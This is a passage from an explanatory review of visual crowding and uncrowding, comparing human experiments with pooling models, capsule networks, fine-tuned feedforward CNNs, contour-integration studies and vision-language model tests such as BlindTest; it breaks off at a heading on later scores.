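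With further diamonds, accuracy rose back towards 50%. This is the opposite of uncrowding, although it looks similar on a graph, because the decoder has less usable information as its accuracy approaches 50% from below. For example, if accuracy is 30% with one diamond and 40% with seven, reversing the answers would give 70% and 60%.

The result also affects how to interpret the other scores. A drop in accuracy may mean that the layer has lost the offset, or that the flankers have changed the activity in a way the decoder never learned to handle. The second explanation was at least partly true for diamonds. It may also apply to other shapes whose scores stay above 50%, since a flanker could reverse the signal on some trials but not others. Measuring what the layer still contains would require training a new decoder on verniers inside shapes and testing it on new examples.

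The comparison with people would still be meaningful, because people benefit from a row of squares without special training on squares, and we can ask whether a decoder trained on verniers and squares separately would benefit too. But the experiment tests the network and decoder together, so the decoder may cause some of the failure.

### Which parts of the image count

To find out what the decoders were relying on, the researchers covered parts of the image. They slid a patch of noise, 6 by 6 pixels, over the whole display and recorded how the decoder's output changed at each position. For each layer the score was, in effect,

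(*p* correct − *p* wrong with the patch) − (*p* correct − *p* wrong without it).

If the decoder gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 without the patch and 0.6 with it, the score is (0.6 − 0.4) − (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.4. A negative score means the patch covered something useful, and a positive score means it covered something harmful. The researchers averaged the scores for left and right offsets so a general preference for one answer wouldn't distort the map.

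They made maps for a vernier alone, a vernier in one square, a row of seven squares, and a row of alternating squares and stars. In AlexNet and both versions of ResNet50, the decoders depended almost entirely on the area around the vernier. Covering the vernier usually made them less accurate, covering part of the surrounding shape usually made them more accurate, and covering the distant shapes generally had no effect. In one of the few exceptions, covering part of the vernier in the single square sometimes improved the answer, perhaps because the decoder had mistaken a side of the square for one of the vernier's bars.

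For people, by contrast, the distant squares change the result. The maps therefore fit the idea that these networks don't show uncrowding because they don't take the whole arrangement into account. But the maps are limited evidence for this, because each flanker was 18 pixels across and the patch covered at most a ninth of the area around one shape. Covering such a small piece still leaves a row of seven squares, and people might not notice the difference either. Removing whole squares would be a better test of the arrangement.

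The maps also seem somewhat at odds with the accuracy scores. If distant flankers had no effect, seven squares should be exactly as harmful as three, but accuracy often kept falling as more squares were added. Each distant flanker may have a small effect that adds up across the row. The published maps would hide such small effects because they combine the layers and leave out anything below 40% of the strongest response, although the researchers also provide maps without the cutoff.

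### Breeding an easier display

In all these tests, the experimenters chose the flanker arrangements. Bornet and colleagues instead used an automatic search that Van der Burg, Olivers and Cass had developed for people in 2017. The observer judges the tilt of a bar among 284 flankers, each vertical or horizontal. The flankers can be arranged in 2²⁸⁴ ways, far too many to test, so a *genetic algorithm* generates easier displays from the ones that have worked best.

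The procedure starts with 20 random displays. The observer does 12 trials on each, and the four displays with the highest accuracy become parents. Each new display takes each flanker's orientation from one of two parents, chosen at random with equal probability, and each flanker then has a 4% chance of a random change. This produces 12 new displays, and the cycle repeats for six generations. If a flanker's orientation affects the task, the helpful orientation should become more common at that position. Otherwise, the orientation there should vary at random.

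People's accuracy rose a good deal over the six generations, mostly because of changes to the bars right next to the target. Changes to other bars within 1 degree had weaker effects. The target was 6 degrees from fixation, so Bouma's law would have allowed interference from as far as 3 degrees away. In a sparse display with four flankers, the same kind of bars did interfere over roughly that distance. Interference apparently covered a shorter distance in the dense display.

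The number of flankers stays the same here, so this isn't uncrowding, but it poses a related problem for a model with a fixed window. With the row of squares, elements outside Bouma's window affect the target, while in the dense display, most elements inside the window do not. The model's window would have to be both wider and narrower than Bouma's law allows.

Bornet's team ran the procedure on seven models in place of people. A model built to follow Bouma's law and a model that pools population codes both improved, but through changes to flankers all over the window. With AlexNet and a texture model, the procedure found no displays that steadily raised accuracy. The three models with a grouping stage, including LAMINART, improved, and their improvement depended on the nearest neighbours, as it did in people.

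With narrower windows, the pooling models could match the result for dense displays, but they no longer followed Bouma's law in sparse ones.

AlexNet's failure is less informative than that of the other pooling models. Earlier in the same study, changing the proportion of vertical bars had not affected AlexNet as it affected people, so the procedure may have had little difference in accuracy between displays to select on. The procedure is also noisy. With 12 trials and a true accuracy of 67%, a display's measured accuracy will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, so many of the displays chosen as parents will have scored well by luck. Bornet and colleagues accept that more generations might produce better displays for the pooling models, but they reply that people improved within six generations and that a model of human vision should too.

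The displays suited LAMINART, which groups by alignment, because vertical and horizontal bars on a regular grid are either perfectly aligned or not aligned at all. The model also had the advantage that its interference stage was fitted to people's results for sparse displays. Bornet's team expects the contour mechanism to fail on natural images, which have so many edges that it would find illusory contours everywhere.

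### Can pooling be saved?

Ruth Rosenholtz co-authored the 2019 comparison in which the Texture Tiling Model failed to produce uncrowding. That same year, she and colleagues argued that pooling could still be right, mainly because a person's answer depends both on what the visual system encodes and on how the person uses that information to decide.

Pooling leaves people unsure where things are. This is especially damaging with a vernier, because a detector for the offset that is slightly to one side may respond to the edge of a flanker and give the wrong answer. Anything that helps the observer find the vernier should therefore improve performance. A long row of squares may form a clear group from which the vernier stands out, and so act as a cue to which part of the image to judge. In this account, adding squares helps the observer make better use of the vernier's representation, even if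 the representation itself doesn't improve.

A 2015 experiment by Rosen and Pelli shows that such cues can matter. People identified a letter whose polarity differed from its neighbours', for example a white letter among black ones. They didn't know whether the target would be black or white, but they could look for the odd one out. When the experimenters added outer rings of letters with the target's polarity, the target was no longer unique, and the critical spacing increased.

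Rosenholtz's group applies the same reasoning to Manassi's line flankers. Long lines look quite unlike the vernier, so the task is easy however many there are. It stays hard with any number of lines that look like the vernier, because they offer no cue. In a third condition, extra flankers improve performance, perhaps because they join into an extended object distinct from the vernier. In the easier conditions, synthetic images from the Texture Tiling Model preserved both the vernier's offset and its difference from the flankers. The group also notes that similar effects occur at the centre of gaze, so they may have little to do with crowding itself.

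The argument has an obvious gap, which Rosenholtz and colleagues acknowledge. For some of the vernier displays, the model's representation of the target gets worse as flankers are added, and a cue can't help if the information about the target has been lost.

Bornet, Choung and colleagues (2021) replied with a broader test in *Global and high-level effects in crowding*. They ran the Texture Tiling Model on the displays from six studies of grouping and of crowding between faces. The model explained none of the effects and behaved like a simple pooling model. They also tested the cueing account and reported that cues used after perception can't predict the effects of grouping.

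Choung's team reached the same conclusion about the model with its whole and partial squares. The researchers made 30 synthetic images for each condition and had a program look for a left or right vernier in them. More squares led to more errors, and whole squares did more harm than their separate sides, both contrary to the human results. LAMINART did better with whole squares, but it also showed uncrowding with the horizontal sides alone, which people did not. (Choung's team got the closest match from capsule networks, which combine convolution with a recurrent grouping process.)

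The results with partial squares are also hard to explain by cueing. A regular row of lines is also easy to tell apart from a vernier, and the central square was always complete, so the lines should have helped somewhat as a cue. Choung and colleagues add that people judged the proportions of the central square equally well with or without a vernier inside to mark its location. They take this as evidence that uncertainty about location doesn't cause crowding. This evidence is stronger for the square than for the vernier, because finding a shape about 1.6 degrees wide takes much less precision than placing a detector on a tiny offset.

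The critics have the stronger case on the Texture Tiling Model. It has failed to reproduce uncrowding in several sets of displays, whether people or a program judged its output, and its defenders concede some of the failures. But these failures don't rule out every model that pools many features. Another set of statistics might keep more of the vernier, and a later stage might then use the grouping of the flankers to find it.

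The two sides are also closer than the dispute suggests, since both think grouping matters. Doerig, Bornet and their colleagues think it determines which elements interfere with the target, while Rosenholtz's group thinks it helps the observer after the interference has happened.

Doerig and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the grouping account can be circular. Without an independent measure of grouping, one can always explain weak crowding by saying that the flankers must have formed a group. People's reports of what belongs together correlate with their thresholds, which makes the argument less circular. But cues that should produce grouping don't always work as expected. Moore and Zheng raised one such challenge in a 2024 study, using cues that suggest one surface continues behind another. Schwetlick, Manassi and colleagues respond to it in *Does surface completion fail to support uncrowding?*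 (2025).

The dispute matters for the network experiments because in 2020 Doerig's team trained the decoders only on images with the vernier outside the flankers, then tested them with the vernier inside. If people benefit from a row of squares partly because it shows them where the vernier is, these decoders had no chance to learn that cue. If the decoders learned anything from the flankers about the vernier's location, it was that the vernier was outside them, so a longer row may even have misled the decoders.

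## Does the missing effect come from the network's design or its training?

Training matters more than the early tests suggested. A feedforward network showed no uncrowding after ordinary training on photographs, but in some runs it did after further training on verniers. A feedforward design therefore doesn't rule out the effect. Design still affects how easily a network acquires it, and timing experiments suggest that people may produce the effect through a slower, recurrent process.

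### The argument that feedforward networks can't do it

After testing AlexNet and ResNet50, Doerig and colleagues concluded that feedforward CNNs "cannot produce human-like global shape computations". They give their reasoning in their 2019 comparison of models. A CNN represents whole objects in its later layers but has no connections from those layers back to earlier ones, so what the later layers compute about a row of squares can't change how the earlier layers process the vernier. They argued that distant squares therefore can't stop the nearby square from interfering with the vernier.

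This argument also depends on two doubtful premises: that the early layers destroy the offset when a flanker is present, so no later layer can recover it, and that distant flankers can help only by changing the early layers. If the early layers merely mix the vernier's signal with the flanker's, a later layer that receives the mixture and covers the whole row could separate them without sending anything back. ResNet50's below-chance scores with diamonds suggest such mixing.

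A made-up example shows how this could work. Let the response near the vernier be

*r* = *s* + *c*,

where *s* is +1 for a right offset and −1 for a left one, and *c* is whatever the surrounding square adds. The value of *c* changes from image to image but is the same for every square in a row. A later unit estimates *c* from each square, with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 2. It averages the estimates and subtracts the average from *r*. With *n* squares, the remaining error has a standard deviation of 2/√*n*, so

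accuracy = Φ(√*n*/2),

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the pooling model. Accuracy is 69% with one square and 91% with seven. With no squares there is nothing to subtract, and accuracy is 100%. All the signals travel forwards, yet the model shows both crowding and uncrowding.

Mathematically, a large enough feedforward network can also approximate practically any function, which Doerig's team accepts. A recurrent loop that runs a fixed number of times can be written out as a longer chain of feedforward layers that share their weights. So "cannot" is too strong if it refers to every possible feedforward network. The more interesting claim is that feedforward networks of realistic size won't develop uncrowding after realistic training.

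### Capsules and routing by agreement

Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues (2020) defended roughly this narrower claim in *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation*, arguing that recurrence makes grouping more efficient and that networks of different designs generalise differently from the same training images. They tested this with a design that has grouping built in.

A *capsule* is a group of units whose activities form a vector. The vector's direction describes properties of an object, such as its orientation, and its length reflects how likely the object is to be present. Lower capsules represent parts, and higher capsules represent wholes. For each image, a procedure called *routing by agreement* determines how much of each lower capsule's output goes to each higher capsule. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published the version used here in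 2017.

Lower capsule *i* has output *u*ᵢ. The network multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a prediction of what higher capsule *j* should look like:

*p*ᵢⱼ = *W*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ.

Each lower capsule divides its output among the higher ones. The shares come from scores *b*ᵢⱼ, which start at zero for every image, and a softmax function makes the shares add up to one:

*c*ᵢⱼ = exp(*b*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*b*ᵢₖ).

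Each higher capsule adds up the predictions it receives, weighted by these shares:

*s*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ.

A "squashing" step keeps the direction of this sum but brings its length below one, so that the length can stand for a probability:

*v*ⱼ = (|*s*ⱼ|² / (1 + |*s*ⱼ|²)) × (*s*ⱼ / |*s*ⱼ|).

Finally, the score rises if a lower capsule's prediction points the same way as the higher capsule's output, and falls if it points the opposite way:

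*b*ᵢⱼ ← *b*ᵢⱼ + *p*ᵢⱼ · *v*ⱼ.

The procedure then goes back to the softmax and repeats. The matrices *W* stay fixed throughout, because the network learned them during training.

Doerig's team illustrates routing with a triangle and a rectangle that could form either a house or a boat. In a simplified version, both parts predict the same boat, (1, 0), but they predict houses that point in opposite directions, (0, 1) and (0, −1). At the start, each part sends half its output to each whole. The boat's sum is

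0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (1, 0),

which squashing shortens to (0.5, 0). The house's predictions cancel, so its output is zero. Each part's score for the boat goes up by (1, 0) · (0.5, 0) = 0.5, and its score for the house stays at zero. The boat's share is now

exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(0)) ≈ 0.62.

In the second round, the boat's sum has a length of 1.25, which squashing reduces to 0.61, and the boat's share rises to 0.75. In the third round, the length after squashing reaches 0.69. The network groups the parts into a boat because that is the only object for which their predictions match.

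The same arithmetic may explain why extra flankers could help. Suppose that each square in a display predicts (1, 0) for a capsule that represents groups of squares, and ignore the responses of the other higher capsules. With one square, the sum has a length of 0.5 and the output a length of 0.2. With five squares, these lengths are 2.5 and 0.86. After one round, each square sends 55% of its output to the group capsule if it is alone and 70% if there are five, so the share it sends to the vernier's capsule falls faster in a larger group.

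### Verniers and shapes, never together

The networks had two convolutional layers and two layers of capsules. Doerig's team set the receptive fields of the lower capsules to about the size of one shape, and gave the upper layer one type of capsule for verniers and one for each of six shapes. Every training image showed either a vernier alone or one, three or five identical shapes. The networks learned to identify the shape, count the shapes and determine the direction of the vernier's offset. No training image contained both a vernier and a shape, so every crowded display was outside the training distribution.

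Doerig and colleagues trained ten such networks and averaged their results. A single shape around the vernier lowered accuracy, and five identical shapes raised it again. When two kinds of shape alternated, accuracy mostly stayed low, as it does in people. Accuracy didn't drop when the team placed the vernier outside the flankers, so the mere presence of a second object in an unfamiliar image didn't cause the errors.

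The researchers reconstructed the image from the capsules to see what the capsules represented. With one flanker, the reconstructed vernier was poor and sometimes had the wrong offset. With five identical flankers, the network reconstructed both the vernier and the flankers well. The researchers think a single capsule can't represent two objects well, so the vernier is represented poorly when it shares a capsule with a flanker. This is much like pooling, except that it depends on how the network has grouped the display.

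In a few of the alternating displays, the networks showed uncrowding where people typically don't. The reconstructions in these cases often showed only one kind of shape. For example, one input mixed diamonds with stars, and its reconstruction looked like a group of stars. The grouping rule still explains the result, but the networks were evidently worse than people at telling the shapes apart.

To test whether any network would have done as well after this training, the researchers replaced the capsule layers with an ordinary fully connected layer, then with one that had recurrent connections within the layer, and then with one that fed back to the layer below. They kept the number of units the same and matched the number of recurrent steps to the number of routing rounds. All these networks learned the training tasks, but none showed uncrowding, so recurrence alone was not enough. This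 agrees with the failure of Zhaoping's recurrent V1 model in the 2019 comparison.

The controls aren't perfectly matched, though. In the capsule networks, the decoder read the offset from the vernier capsule alone. In the other networks, it read from the whole last layer, which also carries activity from the flankers. Part of the capsule networks' separation of target from flankers was therefore built into the readout. This can't be the whole explanation, because the capsule networks also failed with a single flanker. Still, a fairer control would give the ordinary networks a separate set of units for verniers. The feedforward control was also much shallower than a network with eight, or even three, rounds of routing written out as layers.

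Doerig's team points out another limitation, which is that the networks learned what to group from their training. They saw groups of identical shapes but no mixed groups, and then grouped only identical shapes. The controls had the same training and didn't benefit from it, so the design did contribute something. But the experiment doesn't explain where people's grouping preferences come from. The team expected that training on natural images might produce them, but couldn't test this because routing took too much computation to run on a collection the size of ImageNet, the standard set of over a million labelled photographs.

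### How long uncrowding takes in people

If people rely on recurrent grouping, uncrowding should take time. To test this, Doerig's team showed five observers a vernier 5 degrees to the right of fixation for 20 to 640 milliseconds. The flankers were either two vertical lines or two drawings of cuboids. The inner edge of each cuboid was one of those same lines, in the same place.

Both kinds of flanker raised the threshold in brief displays. The lines kept raising it however long the display lasted. With the cuboids, crowding persisted up to about 100 milliseconds, and then thresholds gradually improved. The difference between the two slopes was statistically significant (*p* = 0.003), though there were only five observers. The lines nearest the target were identical in both conditions, so interference from them can't explain the difference.

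The capsule networks behaved similarly when the researchers varied the number of routing rounds. They trained 50 networks on verniers, lines, cuboids and scrambled cuboids, and excluded seven whose accuracy was near chance or near perfect with both kinds of flanker. Increasing the rounds from one to eight reduced errors considerably for cuboids but only slightly for lines. However, all the networks had trained with eight rounds, so some of the errors after one round may have come from stopping the procedure earlier than in training rather than from a need for recurrence.

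The human result also has more than one possible explanation. A blank screen followed each display, so the brain could keep processing a 20-millisecond image after it disappeared. A longer display also provides more signal, and 640 milliseconds leaves time for an eye movement. But either of these should have helped with the lines as well, and performance with the lines did not improve. This is the best evidence that something specific to the cuboids, such as grouping their edges into a solid object, takes time. A slow feedforward process could also take time, so the experiment supports recurrence but doesn't prove it.

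### Does peripheral vision have the feedback it would need?

*The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (Zhaoping, 2026) gives feedback a different role in crowding. In this theory, the brain discards much of the visual information at the output of V1. Later areas form hypotheses about the scene from what remains, then send signals back to V1 to check them against the detail there. This checking serves mainly the central visual field. Crowding affects peripheral vision because the periphery has both reduced information and little feedback to recover more. Tracer injections in marmosets have shown that feedback to V1 from areas involved in recognition is about ten times as dense, per unit of V1's surface, for the centre of the visual field as for the periphery.

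Zhaoping tested an illusion, not crowding. A pair of dots, one black and one white, on a grey background can appear tilted at right angles to its real tilt. People normally see this only in the periphery. Fifteen observers judged the tilt of many such pairs in central vision, in displays that lasted 10 to 100 milliseconds before a mask of random squares replaced them. At 10 milliseconds, they were right significantly less than half the time, so the illusion appeared in central vision. At 100 milliseconds, they were nearly always right. Zhaoping proposes that an early mask replaces the detail in V1 before feedback can use it.

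Zhaoping fitted these results with a model that has a fast feedforward signal, which is wrong for black-and-white pairs, and a later feedback signal, which is right. A one-stage feedforward model with the same number of parameters fitted much worse and couldn't produce scores below chance. This is good evidence for two stages, but weaker evidence that the later stage is feedback, because a second, slower feedforward pathway could also correct an early mistake.

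The theory appears to conflict with the timing of uncrowding. Zhaoping writes that longer viewing can't overcome peripheral crowding through feedback, because the feedback is missing. But with cuboid flankers, longer viewing did help at 5 degrees from fixation.

The conflict may be partly about where the periphery begins. Zhaoping's "central" display was 13.1 degrees wide, so it extended more than 6 degrees from its centre, farther than the vernier among the cuboids. If feedback is still useful at 5 degrees, both results can be correct. This explanation is less convincing for the rows of squares, where people show uncrowding with a vernier 9 degrees out. Measuring the time course at that distance would test it directly. On Zhaoping's account, the benefit of longer viewing should shrink with eccentricity, which the capsule account does not predict.

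The two accounts may also concern different connections. Routing happens between two fairly high stages of the capsule network and does not change its convolutional layers. A comparable loop in the brain could connect later visual areas without returning to V1. Peripheral vision could then lack the feedback that recovers fine detail but still have the recurrence that groups objects. That possibility would reconcile the accounts, but neither experiment shows which connections were responsible.

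Crowding at fixation is harder to explain with Zhaoping's theory. Kurzawski and colleagues measured it in displays lasting 150 milliseconds, but in Zhaoping's model feedback dominates perception after about 30 milliseconds. This crowding occurs over tiny distances, so feedback might reduce it without eliminating it. The theory also predicts that a brief display followed by a mask will produce crowding in central vision. That crowding would need to be stronger than the residual amount to support the theory.

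### A feedforward network that shows uncrowding

Biscione and colleagues (2024) described standard networks as unable to explain uncrowding. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, noted that the tests behind this view had trained only a decoder and left the pretrained network unchanged. Such tests show what features a network has learned from photographs, but not what its design would allow it to learn.

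The researchers used VGG19, a feedforward CNN with 19 layers and small filters, pretrained on ImageNet. As in the later tests of AlexNet, each training image contained a vernier and a group of flankers in separate places. At test, the vernier was at the centre of one, three, five or seven flankers. A linear decoder read the vernier's offset from the last pooling layer. In one version they trained only the decoder, and in the other they used 640,000 images to fine-tune all the convolutional layers along with it.

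With the pretrained layers left unchanged, the network's accuracy was above chance on lone verniers and at chance with any number of flankers. The fine-tuned network did well on lone verniers and worse with one flanker, but its accuracy then rose steadily with three, five and seven flankers. The network had no recurrent connections, capsules or grouping stage, and its training had included no verniers inside shapes.

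This was the clearest case among several runs. About one run in eight failed to learn the training task. Of every seven that learned it, about two showed clear uncrowding. The rest did not improve systematically with more flankers, and some stayed at or near chance. If the four accuracies for each of seven networks fell in random order, two or more networks would show a steady rise only about 3% of the time. This rough calculation makes chance alone a poor explanation for the two successes.

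One network that generalises to crowded displays as humans do is enough to refute the claim that feedforward networks cannot. The success rate still matters a great deal for judging what such networks usually learn, because most of the runs didn't generalise this way even though they all shared a design and a training procedure. Training only one copy of VGG19 could easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

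Doshi and colleagues also tried AlexNet, which never learned to judge crowded verniers, even when they trained it on them directly. They suspect the cause is its first layer, whose large filters move across the image in large steps and may miss a small offset next to a flanker. If they are right, AlexNet's earlier failures are weak evidence about feedforward networks in general. ResNet50 also shrinks the image quickly in its first stages, but less than AlexNet does, so the same worry applies to it less strongly.

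The paper reports no test with mixed shapes, an important omission because people lose much of the benefit when stars alternate with squares. A network that improved equally with mixed flankers would be responding to their number or the width of the row, not to grouping by similarity. The capsule networks passed this test in most cases, so on this point they remain the better match to people.

The network's displays may also have differed from those in the human experiments, where the square encloses the vernier. According to the paper's methods section, each bar of the vernier was 20 pixels long, with a 2-pixel gap between the bars, making the vernier 42 pixels tall. The flankers were 19 pixels across, so the bars would stick out above and below them. Either the network faced a somewhat different task or one of the sizes is a misprint.

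The result also doesn't show that people do uncrowding in a single forward pass. People don't need to practice on hundreds of thousands of verniers, and the fine-tuned network has no equivalent of viewing time, so it can't reproduce the slow improvement with cuboids. Doshi and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't proposing fine-tuning as a theory of how the visual system learns.

VGG19 is hard to compare with the feedforward control in the capsule study because it was far deeper, had already been trained on photographs, and was then trained on images containing both verniers and flankers. That last difference gave it a chance to learn to disregard the flankers. The capsule networks showed uncrowding without any of these advantages, so their design evidently makes uncrowding easier to learn, though it isn't strictly necessary.

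### Finding a contour among fragments

Most of the same paper concerns *contour integration*, the ability to see separate fragments as one continuous line. This is a simpler kind of grouping than uncrowding, but researchers had widely assumed that it needs connections within a layer or feedback from later layers. Each image contained 256 small striped patches. In half the images, 12 of the patches lined up along a path and the rest had random orientations. Each image with a path had a matching image in which those 12 patches kept their positions but were randomly oriented, so a network couldn't succeed from the patches' positions alone.

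After fine-tuning on the contour task, AlexNet's best layer reached 94.3% accuracy, where chance was 50%. An untrained AlexNet never exceeded 60% in any layer, and one trained only on ImageNet reached at most 68%. The fine-tuned network relied on the patches' alignment along the path, not just on neighbouring patches having similar orientations. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers moved the patches up to 8 pixels off the path in either direction.

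To find out what made this possible, they built "PinholeNets", versions of AlexNet with much smaller receptive fields, and fine-tuned them from the last convolutional layer. Neighbouring patches on a contour were about 32 pixels apart.

| Network | Receptive field in last convolutional layer | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on contours |
|---|---|---|---|
| P11 | 11 pixels | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| P17 | 17 pixels | 49.3% | 57.0% |
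| P31 | 31 pixels | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| P33 | 33 pixels | 53.9% | 70.7% |
| AlexNet | 195 pixels | about 56% | 88.8% |

All these networks can recognise objects, but the ones with small receptive fields are poor at finding contours. Better object recognition doesn't explain AlexNet's lead on contours. When the researchers stopped its ImageNet training halfway, at 50.2% accuracy, it still reached 89.3% on contours after fine-tuning.

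Access to the whole image isn't enough either. The PinholeNets' later, fully connected layers receive input from every part of the image, but decoders attached there still did worse than AlexNet's. The two smallest networks could hardly do the task, because their convolutional units never cover more than one patch. Doshi and colleagues conclude that receptive fields need to grow gradually, so that the network can join neighbouring patches into short pieces and short pieces into longer ones. But their smaller networks also had no max pooling between the convolutional layers, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of receptive field growth from that of pooling.

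A late unit with a wide receptive field can still depend on fine detail, such as whether patches a few pixels wide are aligned. This matters for the argument against feedforward uncrowding, because a wide receptive field alone doesn't mean that the detail is lost. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the same process could explain uncrowding in VGG19, though they didn't test receptive fields on that task.

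How closely the network resembled people depended on the contours it was trained on. In an experiment with 78 people, accuracy fell as the contours became more curved. A network fine-tuned on a wide range of curves did better than people on the sharpest ones, and its results for individual images correlated with theirs at only 0.19. With the same design but fine-tuning only on gentle curves, with turns of about 20 degrees between patches, the correlation rose to 0.77. The reliability of the human data limited the correlation to about 0.79.

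### More training data, or a better design?

Fine-tuning gives a network practice on the task being tested. A more natural question is whether enough ordinary training would produce grouping by itself. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest relevant comparison, with 50 people and 1,038 networks from 13 design families. Michael Herzog co-wrote both this study and the capsule study.

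People and networks had to name everyday objects, with 12 possible answers, from outlines broken into fragments. The fragments were either short line segments that followed the outline or dots with no direction. People could still name half the objects when only 35% of the fragments remained. Most of the networks were barely above chance at that level, even after the researchers trained a decoder for each network on similar fragmented images.

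Accuracy correlated strongly with the amount of training data (0.81 across all the networks) and less with the amount of computation per image (0.33). In an analysis of all three factors, the design family mattered less on average than the other two. Only networks trained on around five billion images began to approach human accuracy. GPT-4o, a large commercial model that accepts both text and images, came close to human accuracy without any training on the fragments.

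People did better with line segments than with dots, presumably because the segments' directions help to link them. The networks also did better with segments. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this advantage *integration bias*, and it was stronger in networks trained on more data (a correlation of 0.59). The researchers take this as evidence that networks can learn contour integration from data, without special connections for it.

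One of the design families, CORnet-S, is recurrent. With trained decoders, its networks averaged 29% correct across all conditions, compared with 30% for AlexNet and 31% for the ResNets. The families differed somewhat in their training data, but these averages show no sign that recurrence alone helped. This fits the capsule study, where ordinary recurrent connections didn't produce uncrowding either.

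The correlation with training data should be interpreted with some care. The researchers trained about half the networks themselves, in some cases on only a few hundred images, and networks trained on so few images would do badly at almost any visual task. The networks with the largest training sets also tend to be larger and to be trained differently, for example by matching pictures to captions. The study is mostly observational, and an average over design families can hide one design that matters a lot. The 13 families didn't include capsule networks.

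Lonnqvist's team ran one experiment in which they changed only the training. They trained ResNet-18, a modest CNN, on ordinary photographs and fragmented versions of them. It developed an integration bias and relied more on shape than a network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained to do so, but its accuracy on ordinary colour images fell slightly. Training on fragments can therefore substitute for some of the effect of scale, as fine-tuning did for Doshi's networks.

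The fragmented objects had no flankers, and people looked directly at them. Uncrowding requires more than joining the pieces of one object, and the ResNet50 that had learned to rely on shape still showed no uncrowding. A direct test would be to show the displays of verniers and squares, including the mixed rows, to networks trained on billions of images, without first fine-tuning those networks on verniers.

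## Do transformers and vision-language models fail when objects are close together?

In 2024, vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often failed on a test in which shapes or letters were close together. By early 2026, some models scored about 97% on the same test. It is still unknown whether any of them show crowding as people do. There appears to be no published experiment that places flankers around a target, moves them away in steps, and finds the distance at which one of these models can identify the target again. Most of the relevant studies instead vary the number of objects, their size or their meaning.

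### How the models turn an image into an answer

Most vision-language models process images with a *vision transformer*, which cuts the image into square patches. The patches are 12 to 16 pixels wide in the recent models listed by Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) in *The Last Visible Pixel*. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, called a *token*, and adds information about the patch's position. A colour patch 16 pixels wide contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a common size of vision transformer also uses 768 numbers per token. The conversion therefore doesn't have to discard any information, even if the patch contains pieces of two letters.

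The tokens then exchange information through *attention*. From each token, the network computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, using weights it learned in training. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query. The network adds up all the values, multiplied by these weights, and uses the sum to update token *i*. It repeats this with new queries, keys and values in each layer. Any patch can affect any other from the first layer on, however far apart they are.

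Attention is still a form of averaging, so it can mix a target with its flankers. In the toy model of pooling, the target had a signal of 1 and two upright flankers had a signal of 0. If the target's token gives all three the same score, the average is 1/3, as before. If it scores itself 3 points higher than each flanker, the average is e³/(e³ + 2), or about 0.91. Ordinary pooling has a fixed window, whereas attention weights depend on the image. By the second layer, the weight given to a nearby square can also depend on squares at the far end of the row. Distant flankers can therefore change how the network processes the target without feedback, which Doerig's team thought a feedforward CNN couldn't do.

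Other parts of the pooling account still apply. Small objects can share a token, and because the patches are the same size everywhere, nothing in the basic design makes interference grow with eccentricity.

*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps. A vision-language model first resizes the picture to fit a limit on the number of pixels. The vision transformer, or *encoder*, then produces a grid of tokens, and some models merge each block of four patches into one. A *projector* converts the tokens into a form the language model accepts. The language model receives them together with the question and writes the answer. In one model that Ge's team studied, each final token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture 448 pixels square becomes 256 tokens. Detail can disappear in the resizing or the encoder, or it can reach the language model and have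 no effect on the answer.

### BlindTest

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, noticed that GPT-4o did very well on standard eye charts, where the symbols are spaced apart. They built a test, BlindTest, from simple shapes that touch, overlap or nearly touch. They expected models to have trouble with it because the encoder usually processes the picture without access to the question, so it can't give extra weight to the relevant details.

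The seven tasks were to count the crossings of two lines, decide whether two circles overlap or touch, name a circled letter in a word, count overlapping shapes, count nested squares, count the rows and columns of a grid, and count the paths between two stations on a simple map. Four leading models of the time averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78%.

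The circle task varied the gap most systematically. GPT-4o was at least 97% correct when the circles overlapped. When the gap was one-twentieth of a circle's diameter, it was correct only 18% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it usually answered that the circles overlapped or touched. Accuracy rose to 34% at one-tenth of a diameter and 57% at one-fifth. Spacing therefore affected accuracy, but detecting a gap is more a test of acuity than of crowding, because the model doesn't have to identify either circle.

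Of the seven tasks, naming a circled letter is the closest to a crowding task. The models could read each test word and recognise a red oval on its own. When the oval was drawn around one letter of a word, they named that letter correctly 79% of the time on average. In one published example, the circled letter was the *l* in "Acknowledgement", and the three models that got it wrong answered *o*, *w* and *o*, which are the two letters just before it. People also tend to report flankers under crowding, but a model that misjudged the oval's position would make the same mistakes.

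Adding space improved most models' accuracy, and some reached nearly 100%. LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model, gained 20 percentage points at identifying circled letters when the letters were farther apart. Claude 3 Sonnet gained 63 points at counting circles, but moving overlapping circles apart also removes the overlap that made them hard to count. The letter result is therefore better evidence that closeness itself lowered accuracy.

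Rahmanzadehgervi's team then trained linear decoders on the image features of two small open models. The decoders were at least 99.47% correct on the two-circle task and on counting line crossings, whether the features came from before or after the projector. The complete models did much worse, so on these tasks the language model failed to use information it had received. The team couldn't run this check on the four commercial models, whose internal activity isn't public, and did not report the same result for circled letters.

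### Scores since 2024

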